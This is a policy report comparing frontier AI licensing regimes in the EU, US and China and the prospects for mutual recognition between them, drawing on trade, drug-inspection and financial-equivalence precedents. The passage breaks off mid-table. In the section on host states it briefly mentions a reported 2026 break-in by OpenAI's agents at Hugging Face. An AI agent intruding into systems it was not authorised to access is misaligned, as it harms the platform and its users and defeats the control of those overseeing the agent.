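# Mutual recognition and equivalence decisions between national AI licensing regimes

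## National approval of frontier AI and the problem of repeated review

A frontier AI licence is a government approval that a developer needs before it trains or releases a highly capable general-purpose AI model, one that can write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks on a computer. If several states each require a licence, a developer that wants to offer one model in all of them must have it reviewed several times. States have had the same problem with aircraft, banks and personal data, and have often dealt with it by letting one state rely on work already done by another. No states have published an agreement of that kind for frontier AI licences. The national regimes are new and unsettled, and some of them do not issue licences.

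Suppose a developer trains a model in a state that requires a licence, and the regulator there approves it after a 30-day review. The developer then wants to sell access in three other states, each with its own licensing law. The state that first reviewed and approved the model is the home state. The other three are host states, and each must decide whether to rely on the home state's approval. If none does, the model goes through four reviews.

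Recognition is a host state's legal acceptance of a foreign approval, test result or regulatory regime in place of its own. It takes two main legal forms. Under a mutual recognition agreement, states accept each other's approvals or test results. In an equivalence decision, a host state finds, usually unilaterally, that foreign rules and supervision achieve the same results as its own, and the foreign state need not offer anything in return.

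A host state can also accept only part of a foreign approval. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or audit that shows whether a product meets given requirements, and it can be separated from the approval decision that follows. A host regulator might trust a foreign laboratory's measurement of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities but decide for itself how much of that ability is acceptable.

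### What repeated review costs and what it buys

One review could realistically take 30 days, the longest period of government access in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the current American system. If the home state and then each of the three host states in the example take 30 days in turn, customers in the last state wait 120 days. Running all four reviews at once cuts the wait to 30 days but gives four governments access to an unreleased model at the same time.

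That access creates a separate risk of leaks. A serious reviewer will want the developer's internal test results, and probably a version of the model with some safeguards switched off. The American order makes access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property protections, evidently to reduce this risk. Each additional review adds more officials and computers from which secrets could leak, and a developer may trust some governments much less than others.

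Fees are harder to estimate, and the American order sets none. The developer would probably spend more on the time of its own safety staff, who would have to explain the same model to four sets of examiners, each with its own forms, but there are no good measurements of this.

These costs have to be weighed against the chance that a second regulator catches what the first one missed. Let *p* be the probability that one review misses a particular dangerous flaw. If four regulators work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is *p*⁴. With *p* at 0.3, an invented number, the risk of a miss falls from 30% to under 1%. This reduction depends on the reviews being independent. If the four regulators run the same tests on the same version of the model, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the risk stays close to 30% however many of them approve it. Repeated review is therefore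 most useful where regulators test differently. Finding a flaw also protects the other states only if the regulator that finds it tells them.

A host state has a further reason to conduct its own review: the first regulator may be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed American framework in which a federal centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could proceed if the centre missed its deadline. Such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the evaluator's staff and tools allow. A host state could therefore face two models from the same process, one tested thoroughly and the other released because the deadline had passed.

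A host state that refuses a model keeps it off its own market but does not stop it from acting across the border. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a warning from the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, that incidents such as the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, are often international. The home state's review therefore matters to every other state, including those that never licensed the model, and a host state may gain more from improving that review than from repeating it.

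Many host states could not repeat another country's review. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how models are deployed, or for reporting incidents. The report cautions against reading these results as a ranking. For a country without its own evaluators, the realistic choice is between recognising another country's review and having no review.

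### The European Union: duties without a licence

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the EU's AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The Act sets special duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. A code of practice describes these duties in more detail.

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the safety chapter of that code with six US state bills, a set of international company commitments and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. Four obligations appeared in all nine: the developer must write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess its model's risks and take measures to reduce them. The EU's code also provides for incident reports, with deadlines that depend on severity.

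Frontier AI developers do not receive a permit under the EU AI Act. They assess their own models, and the Act does not require them to use an outside evaluator. The European Commission enforces the Act, mostly after the fact. In November 2026, it requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can evaluate the models itself and ultimately impose fines and have the models removed from the market.

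In an open letter that Uuk summarises, a group of civil society organisations and researchers complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The signatories are campaigning for tougher enforcement, so they are likely to stress the weak points. Still, a foreign regulator that accepted EU compliance today would be relying largely on the developer's own account, which could be challenged later.

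### The United States: a voluntary framework and an export ban

Anthropic's Mythos model prompted Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos in April because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, already had agreements to test models from five companies before release. The order added a route through the security agencies.

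Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the partners receive the model first. By its terms, the order creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

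On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to CSIS, the directive blocked access for non-US citizens. In practice everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by citizenship. The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

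OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested this. The hold lasted 12 days, until Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk-analysis firm RANE. RANE expected the restrictions to slow American companies and help Chinese competitors abroad.

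Commentators with quite different politics think this is a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary pre-approval regime. The Center for American Progress, which is far more hostile to the administration, reached the same conclusion, as did the journalist Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The best evidence against this view is the text of the order and the fact that OpenAI agreed to a request and did not receive a legal command. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so it is hard to regard the agreement as free.

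This report's definition of a licence includes approvals that are mandatory in practice though not in name, so the American process counts as one for the models it has reached. It is an odd licence, because a licensing authority would normally publish its criteria, apply them and record a decision. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described federal policy in June as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and has declined to publish it.

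The secrecy is a particular problem for host states. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unknown in October: which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.) If the framework does bar sharing with foreign governments, a foreign regulator cannot test an American model before release and must either trust the US government's judgement or reject the model.

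The events of June also showed that a home state's decision can affect every host state at once. The export controls targeted foreigners, and the Foundation for American Innovation understood the first GPT-5.6 preview to be open only to a small set of US companies. Reddy (2026), in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, therefore treats the American framework as a question of other countries' access to frontier models. Recognition concerns whether a host state will accept a model that the model's home state has approved, so it does not help a host state obtain a model that the home state will not release abroad.

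### Three bills before Congress

The American position may change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. None is law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer that satisfied the federal requirements could still face further state ones.

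Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and its revised form contains no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, describes two higher tiers. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a level that roughly five companies reach, would have to retain an independent verification organisation for continuing assessment.

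The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce the job of licensing those verification organisations and sets penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation per day. The July version therefore licenses verifiers rather than models, so a foreign regulator would have no American approval of the model to recognise. The regulator could perhaps recognise the verifier's report, if it trusted the way the Under Secretary picks verifiers.

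Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It would still be a large improvement for other countries, because they could read the statute and cite a decision made under it.

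The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is a discussion draft and the only bipartisan proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The bill would also impose civil penalties and set a floor that states may exceed, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months.

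While Congress considers these, the White House has acted again. Its superintelligence task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Depending on what the auditors produce and who may read it, the United States could soon have a body of conformity assessment without a statutory basis.

### China, and the regimes side by side

China has filing and security assessment rules for AI services. A filing is in effect a licence if the authorities would shut down a service that launched before they had accepted it. If they would only ask for the missing papers, the filing is closer to a registration, and another state could infer little from it about the model's safety.

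The table sets out who decides under each regime, on what evidence, and what the developer has at the end.

| Regime (December 2026) | Who decides | Evidence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer assesses; the European Commission enforces | The developer's risk assessment and safety framework; answers to Commission requests | A continuing duty |
| US framework under Order 14409, with export controls | The NSA director designates models; the administration has controlled releases | A classified cyber benchmark; up to 30 days' access to the model | In name, nothing binding; in practice, a permission |
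| FRONTIER Act (pending) | A Commerce regulator, with private verifiers | Developers' reports, audits and verifiers' assessments | Duties, with a government power to block |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | A Commerce regulator | Assessments by independent verifiers | A licence |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | A duty to meet standards, with a government power to block |
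| China's filing and assessment rules | Chinese authorities | A security assessment | A filing, possibly a licence in practice |

### Why these regimes cannot simply exchange licences

If the home state of the model in the opening example had a law like the MONITOR Act and one of the host states were the EU, the developer's home licence would not replace an EU licence, because the EU does not require one. The developer would still have to maintain a safety framework, report incidents and answer the Commission's questions for as long as the model was on the market, and a one-time approval from the home regulator cannot discharge those continuing duties. The test results behind the licence might well save the developer some work on its risk assessment, but that would be recognition of the test results, which is narrower than recognition of the licence.

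The mismatch is worse in the other direction. A developer that has complied with the AI Act and now wants a licence abroad has no European decision to show, only its own file and the lack of any objection so far from the Commission. A foreign regulator could reasonably give that lack of objection little weight, since the Commission may never have checked. To rely on the EU at all, the foreign state would have to judge the regime as a whole, including the rules, the people who enforce them, and how often they check.

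Even two states that both issue licences may assess different risks. The American benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The US state bills that CSIS compared also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A model could pass the American process without anyone in that process checking whether it helps people make pathogens. A host state that accepted the approval in place of its own would unintentionally drop that check. Because the benchmark is classified, the host state might also have trouble finding out how demanding the cyber test was.

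## What one state can recognise of another's approval

A host state might accept any of five things from a home state, each generally requiring more trust than the last: a test report, the competence of a testing body, a finding that the model meets the host's rules, the foreign approval itself, or the foreign rules and supervision as a whole.

### From test reports to whole regimes

Suppose the AI Security Institute, a British government body, measures how much a model helps a novice work with a dangerous pathogen, and Canada accepts the measurement. Canada still decides how much help is too much, and it can repeat a few tests if the results look odd. It only has to trust that the institute properly tested the model that Canadians will use. That is harder to be sure of for AI than for most goods, because a developer can change a model's safeguards or connect it to new tools without changing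 its name. A useful report would therefore have to identify the exact version and settings tested.

A host state can also approve a testing body in advance and accept the reports it later issues, including those on models not yet built. Mutual recognition agreements in goods trade usually work this way, with laboratories in the exporting country testing products against the importing country's rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a working paper for the OECD, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements. Under a similar agreement for AI, a laboratory in Seoul could test models against Japanese requirements.

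Governments can judge an ordinary laboratory against international standards for testing bodies, but they have much less to judge an AI evaluator against. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi (2024) compared eight policy frameworks and found no consensus on the best ways to manage AI risks. They hoped that national AI safety institutes would build one through joint research and evaluations. The regimes have since converged somewhat, and CSIS found four obligations in all nine texts it examined. Those obligations cover what developers must write down and do, but do not specify how an outside evaluator should test.

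A testing body can go further and certify that a product meets the host state's rules. The Korean laboratory might certify that a model stays below Japan's limit for help with cyberattacks, and Japan would then license the model without further review. The laboratory would have to interpret Japanese law, including any phrase as vague as "unacceptable risk". It would also need access to the rule, so no foreign laboratory could certify a model against the classified American cyber benchmark unless the US government shared it.

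In all these cases the host's own rules still apply. If the host accepts the foreign approval itself, the home state's rules apply instead. If Australia treated a licence under the proposed MONITOR Act as sufficient, an American regulator would in effect decide how much danger Australians should accept. The Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of consumer groups, objected to this in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), arguing that mutual recognition should never cover product approvals and reporting that EU regulators had conceded the point. The paper is a campaigning document, though, and aviation regulators do rely on much of each other's approval work under the US-EU aviation safety agreement. TACD also worried that such agreements tie the partners' standards together and make them harder to improve. That seems a serious problem for AI, where a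 good test can be out of date within a year.

The broadest form of recognition covers a whole regime. A developer may then sell in the host state any model it may lawfully sell in the home state, whether or not anyone has licensed it. For goods, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases of countries recognising each other's rules in this way: the EU's internal market, and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. A product that is legal to sell in Australia or New Zealand is generally legal to sell in the other. Each country mostly assumes that the other's safety objectives match its own. Correia de Brito and colleagues doubt that many others could copy this, because it depends on similar incomes, compatible regulators and a long history of economic integration.

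Even these two countries exclude dangerous products from mutual recognition. Their permanent exemptions include medicines and other therapeutic goods, hazardous substances, industrial chemicals, road vehicles and gas appliances. A model that can find software vulnerabilities or help with pathogens would be an obvious candidate for a similar exemption.

Because the EU does not license general-purpose models, a foreign regulator can recognise only individual European test results or the whole European regime.

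### Acting alone or by agreement

A state can attach conditions to recognition, whether it acts alone or by agreement. *The Magnificent Seven* (Foster, 2024), a survey of ways to reduce duplicate regulation of financial services, gives examples of most combinations. The UK's Overseas Persons Exemption lets foreign firms carry on certain activities without British authorisation, and does not depend on any finding about their home regulators. Australia also acted alone when it exempted foreign firms from its licence in 2003 and 2004, but the firms had to serve only wholesale clients and be supervised under a "sufficiently equivalent" regime by a foreign authority that cooperated effectively with Australia's. France and Hong Kong opened their markets to each other's investment funds in 2017 through a memorandum that is not legally binding. The host still authorises each fund, but does so within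 about a month.

Australia's approach would probably suit frontier AI best, because an unconditional exemption is hard to defend when a single bad release could do serious damage. A host state could exempt a foreign model from its own licence as long as the developer sold it only to vetted businesses, the home regulator had tested it under comparable rules, and the two regulators shared incident reports. The host state could then run its own tests before allowing sales to the public.

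Many countries would have to recognise foreign approvals unilaterally, because a state without its own evaluators has no reviews to offer in return. Most of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed were weak in technical evaluation. Unilateral recognition is also faster, and the host can change its decision without renegotiating a treaty, though that freedom makes the recognition less useful to a developer planning a release.

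*Equivalence as Emerging Principle of EU External Relations Law* distinguishes equivalence decisions about a country's regulatory standards from those about a single firm. There are so few frontier developers that a host state could plausibly examine each one's testing team directly, particularly if it trusted the company more than the company's government. The same article contrasts equivalence, which requires continuing monitoring, with mutual recognition, which it describes as accepting different rules without further checks. That description fits trade inside the EU but not the main mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States, which requires regular audits of testing bodies.

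### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 after four years of negotiation. It was the first major agreement of its kind to cover several sectors, and some estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion.

Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998), each side accepts results from listed testing bodies on the other side that apply the importing side's requirements. Under Article 4, this does not mean that the two sides accept each other's standards. To add a testing body, one side proposes it and the other has 60 days to confirm or object. Each side may set its own level of protection and remove a dangerous product from the market immediately.

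Under Article 19, if the EU separately agrees to accept test results from a third country, the United States does not have to accept them too. An AI agreement would need a similar clause. Without one, licence shopping would be easy, because a developer could get its model approved in the most lenient state that any member recognised and gain access to every member.

The agreement had six sectoral annexes, each with a transition period in which regulators were supposed to build confidence in one another.

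| Sector | Planned transition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | Worked |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | The EU suspended its obligations in 2003 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Started easily; out of operation since 2006 |
| Medicine factory inspections | 3 years | Never fully implemented; replaced in 2017 |
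| Medical devices | 3 years | Transition overran; not working by 2016 |

Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, concluded that the agreement had worked for only about one-fifth of the export flows at the time. The two successful annexes cover telecoms equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, which means that devices do not disrupt one another. Manufacturers in these sectors sold similar equipment worldwide and increasingly built it to international standards. The parties' joint committee has spent most of its effort on these two sectors. Of the 30 decisions listed in the US trade representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, 26 add or remove testing bodies in them.

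Mutual recognition of electrical safety testing between the EU and the United States failed over who should assess the laboratories. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations*, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, would not rely on European authorities' on-site assessments of European laboratories. OSHA had its own system to protect, under which laboratories it recognises must certify electrical products before employers use them. It later declined an EU request to consider accepting manufacturers' own declarations of safety, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*.

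American negotiators had therefore promised something an American regulator would not do. Pelkmans and Correia de Brito stress that domestic regulators must be satisfied, during and after the negotiations, that an agreement will not weaken protection. Likewise, a trade official could sign an agreement on frontier AI models, but the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department would have to carry it out, and both might be unwilling to rely on a foreign laboratory.

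Bargaining between sectors made things worse. To balance the deal, the EU had added three sectors in which it was relatively competitive, and the problems accumulated there. The telecoms annex was even supposed to wait until each side had accepted enough testing bodies for electrical safety. The joint committee's second decision amended the telecoms transition, presumably to remove this obstacle. States that want to recognise each other's AI tests should probably avoid making that recognition depend on concessions in other sectors.

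The medical devices annex is the closest match to today's AI regimes. European manufacturers of lower-risk devices could themselves declare that their products met the rules, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines and devices regulator, certified all devices. The EU AI Act differs from a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act in much the same way, because it relies on the developer's assessment rather than an official decision. The negotiators of the annex needed a 21-page table just to specify the American device types. The three-year transition was still under way in its fourth year, when the FDA, the American standards institute (NIST) and the European Commission issued another joint progress report.

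### Why recognition of medicine inspections took until 2017

The 1998 medicines annex was supposed to let each side use the other's inspection reports on drug factories, so that two teams of inspectors would not visit the same site. These reports can contain details of how a company makes its product, and the trade publication PharmTech lists the protection of commercial information among the main disputes that held up the annex.

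In 2012, Congress gave the FDA authority to enter recognition agreements for drug inspections, according to RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory staff. The agency could also now share certain trade secrets with a foreign government without the company's consent, provided it first certified that the government could protect them and obtained a written promise to do so, as the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) explains. Until 2017, the US and the EU could exchange some confidential information but not complete inspection reports, according to GMP Compliance's *EU-US MRA*.

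The other obstacle was competence, which the FDA assessed separately for each country because EU law sets the general requirements for inspections but national authorities carry them out. American and European teams began auditing each other's systems in May 2014, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European and US regulators agree on mutual recognition*. FDA staff watched the EU audit its own national authorities against 78 indicators, then reviewed each authority's conflict-of-interest rules, training records and sample inspection reports. To pass, an authority had to be "capable" of inspecting well, but its procedures did not have to be identical to the FDA's.

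Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight national authorities and reached the last EU country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. From that date, importers could stop retesting batches of American human medicines if they verified that the controls had been carried out in the United States. Recognition for veterinary medicines took until 29 May 2026, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

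Some of this recognition is very narrow. In its list of recognised authorities, *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the FDA excludes sterile drugs from its recognition of Malta. For human medicines, it accepts Slovak inspections only of factories dedicated to a single chemically synthesised ingredient for oral drugs. An AI regulator could similarly accept a foreign institute's cyber evaluations but not its biological ones.

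After nearly two decades of effort, the US and European drug regulators, which are among the best resourced in the world, recognise each other's factory inspections but still decide separately which medicines to allow. The FDA uses the facts in a European inspection report, but it may still inspect any factory itself and makes its own enforcement decisions.

The secrecy problem would be at least as bad for AI. A thorough test report could reveal a developer's methods and the prompts that defeat its safeguards, so regulators would need legal authority to share it and good reason to trust the recipient's computer security. Recognition could also be slow. For human medicines, five years passed between the first audits and the last recognition of an authority, even though inspectors already shared international standards and had long experience of factories. Most frontier models would be obsolete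 by then, so recognition would have to apply to the evaluator rather than to a particular model.

The comparison with the FDA is weaker on the benefits of recognition. The FDA oversees a great many factories, and relying on another state's inspections frees its own inspectors for riskier ones. AI regulators would save fewer visits because there are few frontier developers. They would mainly gain faster releases and access to specialists they could not hire themselves.

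### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, a testing body in a non-EU country may assess some AI systems as a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out conformity assessment, would. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the testing body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The body would apply EU rules, much as an American laboratory does under the 1998 agreement. Its role would depend on the agreement staying in force, as the lapse of Swiss medical device recognition showed.

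Article 39 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in some regulated products. Many developers of these systems are allowed to assess their own compliance. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices. Even a generous set of agreements would therefore move only a small part of AI testing abroad.

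The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Article 39 for general-purpose models. It gives notified bodies no role in assessing these models, so a foreign body has no official task to take over. A developer can hire a foreign laboratory to help with its own risk assessment, and Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts when it evaluates a model. Neither route obliges the Commission to accept a foreign result. The EU would have to require outside testing of frontier models before it could extend Article 39 to them.

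### Whether trade rules allow a closed club

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a state recognise some foreign approvals and not others, but restrict how it chooses. Which treaty applies depends on how the developer sells the model. Paid access over the internet appears to be a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers. A model inside a medical device or robot is part of a good, so the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) applies. Downloadable models are harder to classify.

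GATS normally requires a member to treat service suppliers from all other members equally, but Article VII lets it recognise licences granted in a particular country, either on its own or by agreement. If it recognises them by agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join the agreement or to make a comparable one. If it acts on its own, it must let other members show that their licences deserve the same treatment. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised barrier to trade.

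Foster points out that an agreement under Article VII, unlike a free trade agreement for services, does not need to cover a wide range of sectors. States could therefore make an agreement that covers only frontier AI licences. Foster also found few notified agreements on financial services, so states have little practice in a comparable field to learn from.

The TBT rules are more encouraging in tone but leave the importing state a lot of discretion. Under Article 2.7, members must give positive consideration to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent if they are satisfied that those regulations fulfil the objectives of their own. Under Article 6, they must accept foreign conformity assessment results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the procedures give equivalent assurance. A regulator with honest doubts about a foreign AI laboratory could refuse recognition under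 either article.

Suppose the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan recognise one another's frontier AI licences, and India asks to join. The three must explain what equivalence requires, look at India's evidence, and apply the same criteria they applied to each other, but they do not have to admit India. They could lawfully refuse if Indian evaluators could not run the necessary pathogen tests.

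A club that admitted only military allies would be much harder to defend, because an alliance is weak evidence of the quality of a country's testing. Secret criteria would also be a problem, because India could not show that it met them.

The members might then need an exception. GATS allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, but not if they discriminate arbitrarily between countries where similar conditions prevail. GATS also lets financial regulators depart from equal treatment for prudential reasons, as *Equivalence as Emerging Principle* explains, but there is no such exception for AI.

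The remaining exception is for national security. Article XIV *bis* of GATS lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as supplying a military establishment or "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel decided that under the matching rule for goods it could review whether such an emergency existed. The United States maintains that each state judges this for itself. A club might be able to justify excluding a country that was attacking its members' computer networks. A general fear that AI is dangerous would probably not be enough, and it would not explain why the club had turned away a friendly country with competent evaluators.

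## Judging foreign rules by outcome: EU financial equivalence and Basel assessments

Before a host state recognises a whole foreign regime, it needs a way to tell whether rules that differ from its own protect its people equally well. Financial regulators have a lot of practice at this. The EU compares what foreign financial rules achieve with what its own achieve. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree minimum standards for international banks, grades its members by how much their departures from those standards matter. Both methods work best where regulators can quantify the result.

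### How the EU reaches an equivalence decision

The European Commission can make an equivalence decision only where an EU law empowers it to. That law also determines what the Commission compares and what follows if the foreign regime passes. The consequences are often modest. For example, a Canadian company can present its accounts in the EU under Canadian accounting standards, and a European bank can hold less capital against some of its exposures in Brazil. Only a few areas of EU law let a foreign firm serve EU customers without opening a branch. Payments law and the rules on UCITS, a common type of European investment fund, have no equivalence clause. The EU AI Act has none for general-purpose models, so the Commission could not declare a foreign frontier AI licence equivalent without new legislation.

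The European Commission's *EU equivalence decisions in financial services policy* (2017) counts 212 decisions covering 32 jurisdictions. Japan had 17 favourable findings, and the United States and Canada had 16 each. By July 2019, about 40 provisions in 17 laws allowed such decisions, and the Commission had made more than 280 of them for over 30 countries, according to its *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). A Commission web page updated in December 2025 lists decisions under 11 laws but gives no new total. These counts make the system look more open than it is, because some decisions do little more than exempt a foreign central bank from certain market rules.

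A foreign government may ask the Commission to assess its regime, but it has no right to an assessment. The Commission first considers whether a decision would benefit EU market participants. It then sends the foreign regulator questionnaires, holds technical talks, and usually takes advice from the EU agency for banking, insurance or securities markets.

An EU equivalence assessment normally has three criteria. The foreign rules must be legally binding, the foreign authorities must supervise and enforce them effectively, and the regime must achieve the same results as the EU's. Some laws add further conditions, such as protection of professional secrets or a way for the foreign country to recognise EU firms in return. The current American framework for frontier AI would probably fail on the first criterion alone, since by its own terms it creates no mandatory requirement.

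The Commission has discretion to refuse a country that meets every criterion, and it also considers sanctions, money laundering, tax cooperation and other foreign policy priorities. If it goes ahead, it generally publishes a draft decision for 30 days of comment. A committee of member state representatives then votes on the draft, and the European Parliament may only observe. If the committee approves, the Commission adopts the decision as an implementing act, a binding measure made under the original law. A few laws provide for a delegated act instead.

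The Commission can limit an equivalence decision to part of a regime, attach conditions or set an end date. Its December 2018 decision on Swiss share trading lasted only until June 2019. For clearing houses and securities depositories, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) must still recognise each foreign firm even after a favourable decision.

### What counts as the same outcome

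The European Commission expects a foreign regime to deliver the outcomes of EU law "in full", though the regime does not have to copy that law. Following international standards helps a country's case, but a country that follows them closely can still fail, because the Commission measures it against EU law.

The Commission wants more proof when the risk is higher. It calls a country "high-impact" if market participants are likely to use the equivalence decision heavily, so that a mistake could threaten financial stability or market integrity in the EU. The 2019 policy allows the EU to expect stronger assurances from such countries. It does not specify these assurances, but two reforms agreed that year are more concrete. If foreign investment firms are likely to become systemically important in the EU, the Commission can find their home regime equivalent only after a detailed assessment. A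 foreign clearing house that matters to EU financial stability faces extra requirements and, as a last resort, may have to serve EU firms through a company authorised in the EU.

An AI regulator could sensibly borrow the idea of asking for more proof where the risk is greater, but it would need to measure risk differently. The financial risk from a foreign market rises roughly with how much business Europeans do there. A frontier model with very few users in a host state could still help one of them make a pathogen. A host state that reviewed foreign developers lightly because their sales were low could miss the most dangerous model on its market.

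Stronger assurances may also be hard to get. The United States would be a high-impact country for nearly every host state because so many people use American models, but a host state whose businesses depend on those models can hardly threaten to refuse them. Unlike the EU, most countries don't have a large market to bargain with.

Commission staff acknowledged in the 2017 paper that equivalence is of limited use where foreign rules do not exist, are less effective or produce markedly different outcomes. These conditions are common in AI regulation today. A host state with a licensing law would find few regimes abroad to compare with its own, and most of those would be too new to have a track record.

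### The dispute over American clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative and pays one if the other defaults. To protect itself, it collects a deposit called margin from the financial firms that are its members. When a member defaults, the clearing house needs time to close out the member's positions, and prices may move against it in the meantime. The liquidation period is the number of days it assumes this will take, and a longer period means more margin.

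American rules required a minimum liquidation period of one day for exchange-traded contracts, while EU rules required two. Both required five days for most privately traded derivatives. The American rules looked laxer for exchange-traded contracts, and Mondaq's *Update on third country equivalence under EMIR* identifies this as the crucial discrepancy that had delayed an equivalence decision.

But the American rules were stricter in another respect. A clearing member often trades for many clients, some of whom have bought a contract that others have sold. American clearing houses had to collect margin on each client's position separately (gross margin). EU law let clearing houses offset clients' purchases and sales against each other and collect margin only on the difference (net margin).

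Suppose a contract needs $1,000 of margin to cover one day of plausible price movement. If each day's movement is independent of the last, risk grows with the square root of time, so two days need about $1,400. One client of a clearing member has bought 100 contracts and another has sold 60. The American clearing house collects $1,000 on each of the 160 contracts. The European one collects $1,400 on each of the 40 that remain after netting. The table also shows the margin collected if both clients have bought, and the margin on contracts that the member holds for itself, which both systems collect net.

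| Positions | American rule: one day | EU rule: two days |
|---|---|---|
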